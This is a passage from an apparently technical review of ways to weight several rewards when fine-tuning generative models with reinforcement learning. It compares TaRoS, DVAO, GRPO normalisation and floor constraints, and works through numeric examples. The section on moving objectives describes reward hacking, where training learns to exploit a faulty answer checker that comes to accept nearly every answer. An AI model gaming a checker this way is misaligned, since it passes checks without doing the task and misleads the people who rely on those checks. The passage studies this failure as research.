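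Li and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.1 and tested it on VBench, an automatic benchmark. With a large vision-language model as judge, the total score was 80.56 for TaRoS and 79.72 for fixed weights. With a specialised video reward model, the scores were 79.84 and 79.46. The untrained generator scored 79.58, so the gains are small, and the experiments do not show whether viewers would notice them. TaRoS also needs thresholds, which Li and colleagues set from rewards recorded in training.

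TaRoS would need care with a Bradley-Terry preference model, because adding a constant to all of the model's scores changes no comparison between responses but does change TaRoS's separation index. For example, the index is 0.25 for scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, and adding 5 to each score lowers it to 0.002.

One aim of TaRoS is to lower the weight of a saturated reward. This often has no effect in GRPO because, as *EmoReward* (2026) notes, constant scores cancel. A lower weight helps only if the remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

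Jiang and colleagues warn that DVAO may give more weight to a poorly designed reward because random noise spreads out its scores. Normalisation can also magnify small differences between nearly equal scores. To limit this, the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) divides each reward by the largest standard deviation that reward has in any group, so a group with nearly equal scores gets small advantages. AdaGRPO's filter skips examples on which its click reward looks unreliable. Neither method establishes whether a widely spread score reflects quality, which requires a comparison with human judgements or checked answers.

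### Problems with a moving objective

When the weights change, the total reward no longer shows whether the model is improving, because a rise may come from the weights alone. Designers have to track each reward separately and choose the final checkpoint by a measure whose definition stays the same throughout training.

A multiplier also lags behind changes in accuracy. Suppose a long period below the floor has raised it to 3, and accuracy then settles 0.02 above the floor. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier falls by 0.01 per step and takes 200 steps to return to 1. Until then, training puts more weight on accuracy than the floor requires. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the multiplier more sensitive to random variation between batches. A Lagrangian baseline in *Multi-Reward Hacking* collapsed, which shows that adjusting weights during training does not guarantee stability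 either.

A floor on a faulty metric can do more damage than a fixed weight. If exploiting an answer check is easier than solving the problems, the multiplier rises until the exploit is worth using. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker came to accept nearly every answer, although very few were correct. That acceptance rate would have met a floor of 90%, allowing the multiplier to fall. A cap on the multiplier, like Zhang and colleagues' cap on their weights, limits the pressure to exploit the metric but can't correct the metric itself.

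The designer still has to make a value judgement under each of these rules. With a constraint, the designer chooses which reward gets a floor, where to set that floor, and which reward training maximises. Girgis and colleagues maximised brevity with a floor on correctness, and maximising correctness with a floor on brevity would generally produce a different model. DVAO still starts from written weights, although Jiang and colleagues call it free of hyperparameters. The gradient rule gives weight to what the model can currently learn, which may not be what users need. A floor at least expresses the choice in terms that people outside the project can discuss, such as the share of medical answers that must be correct.
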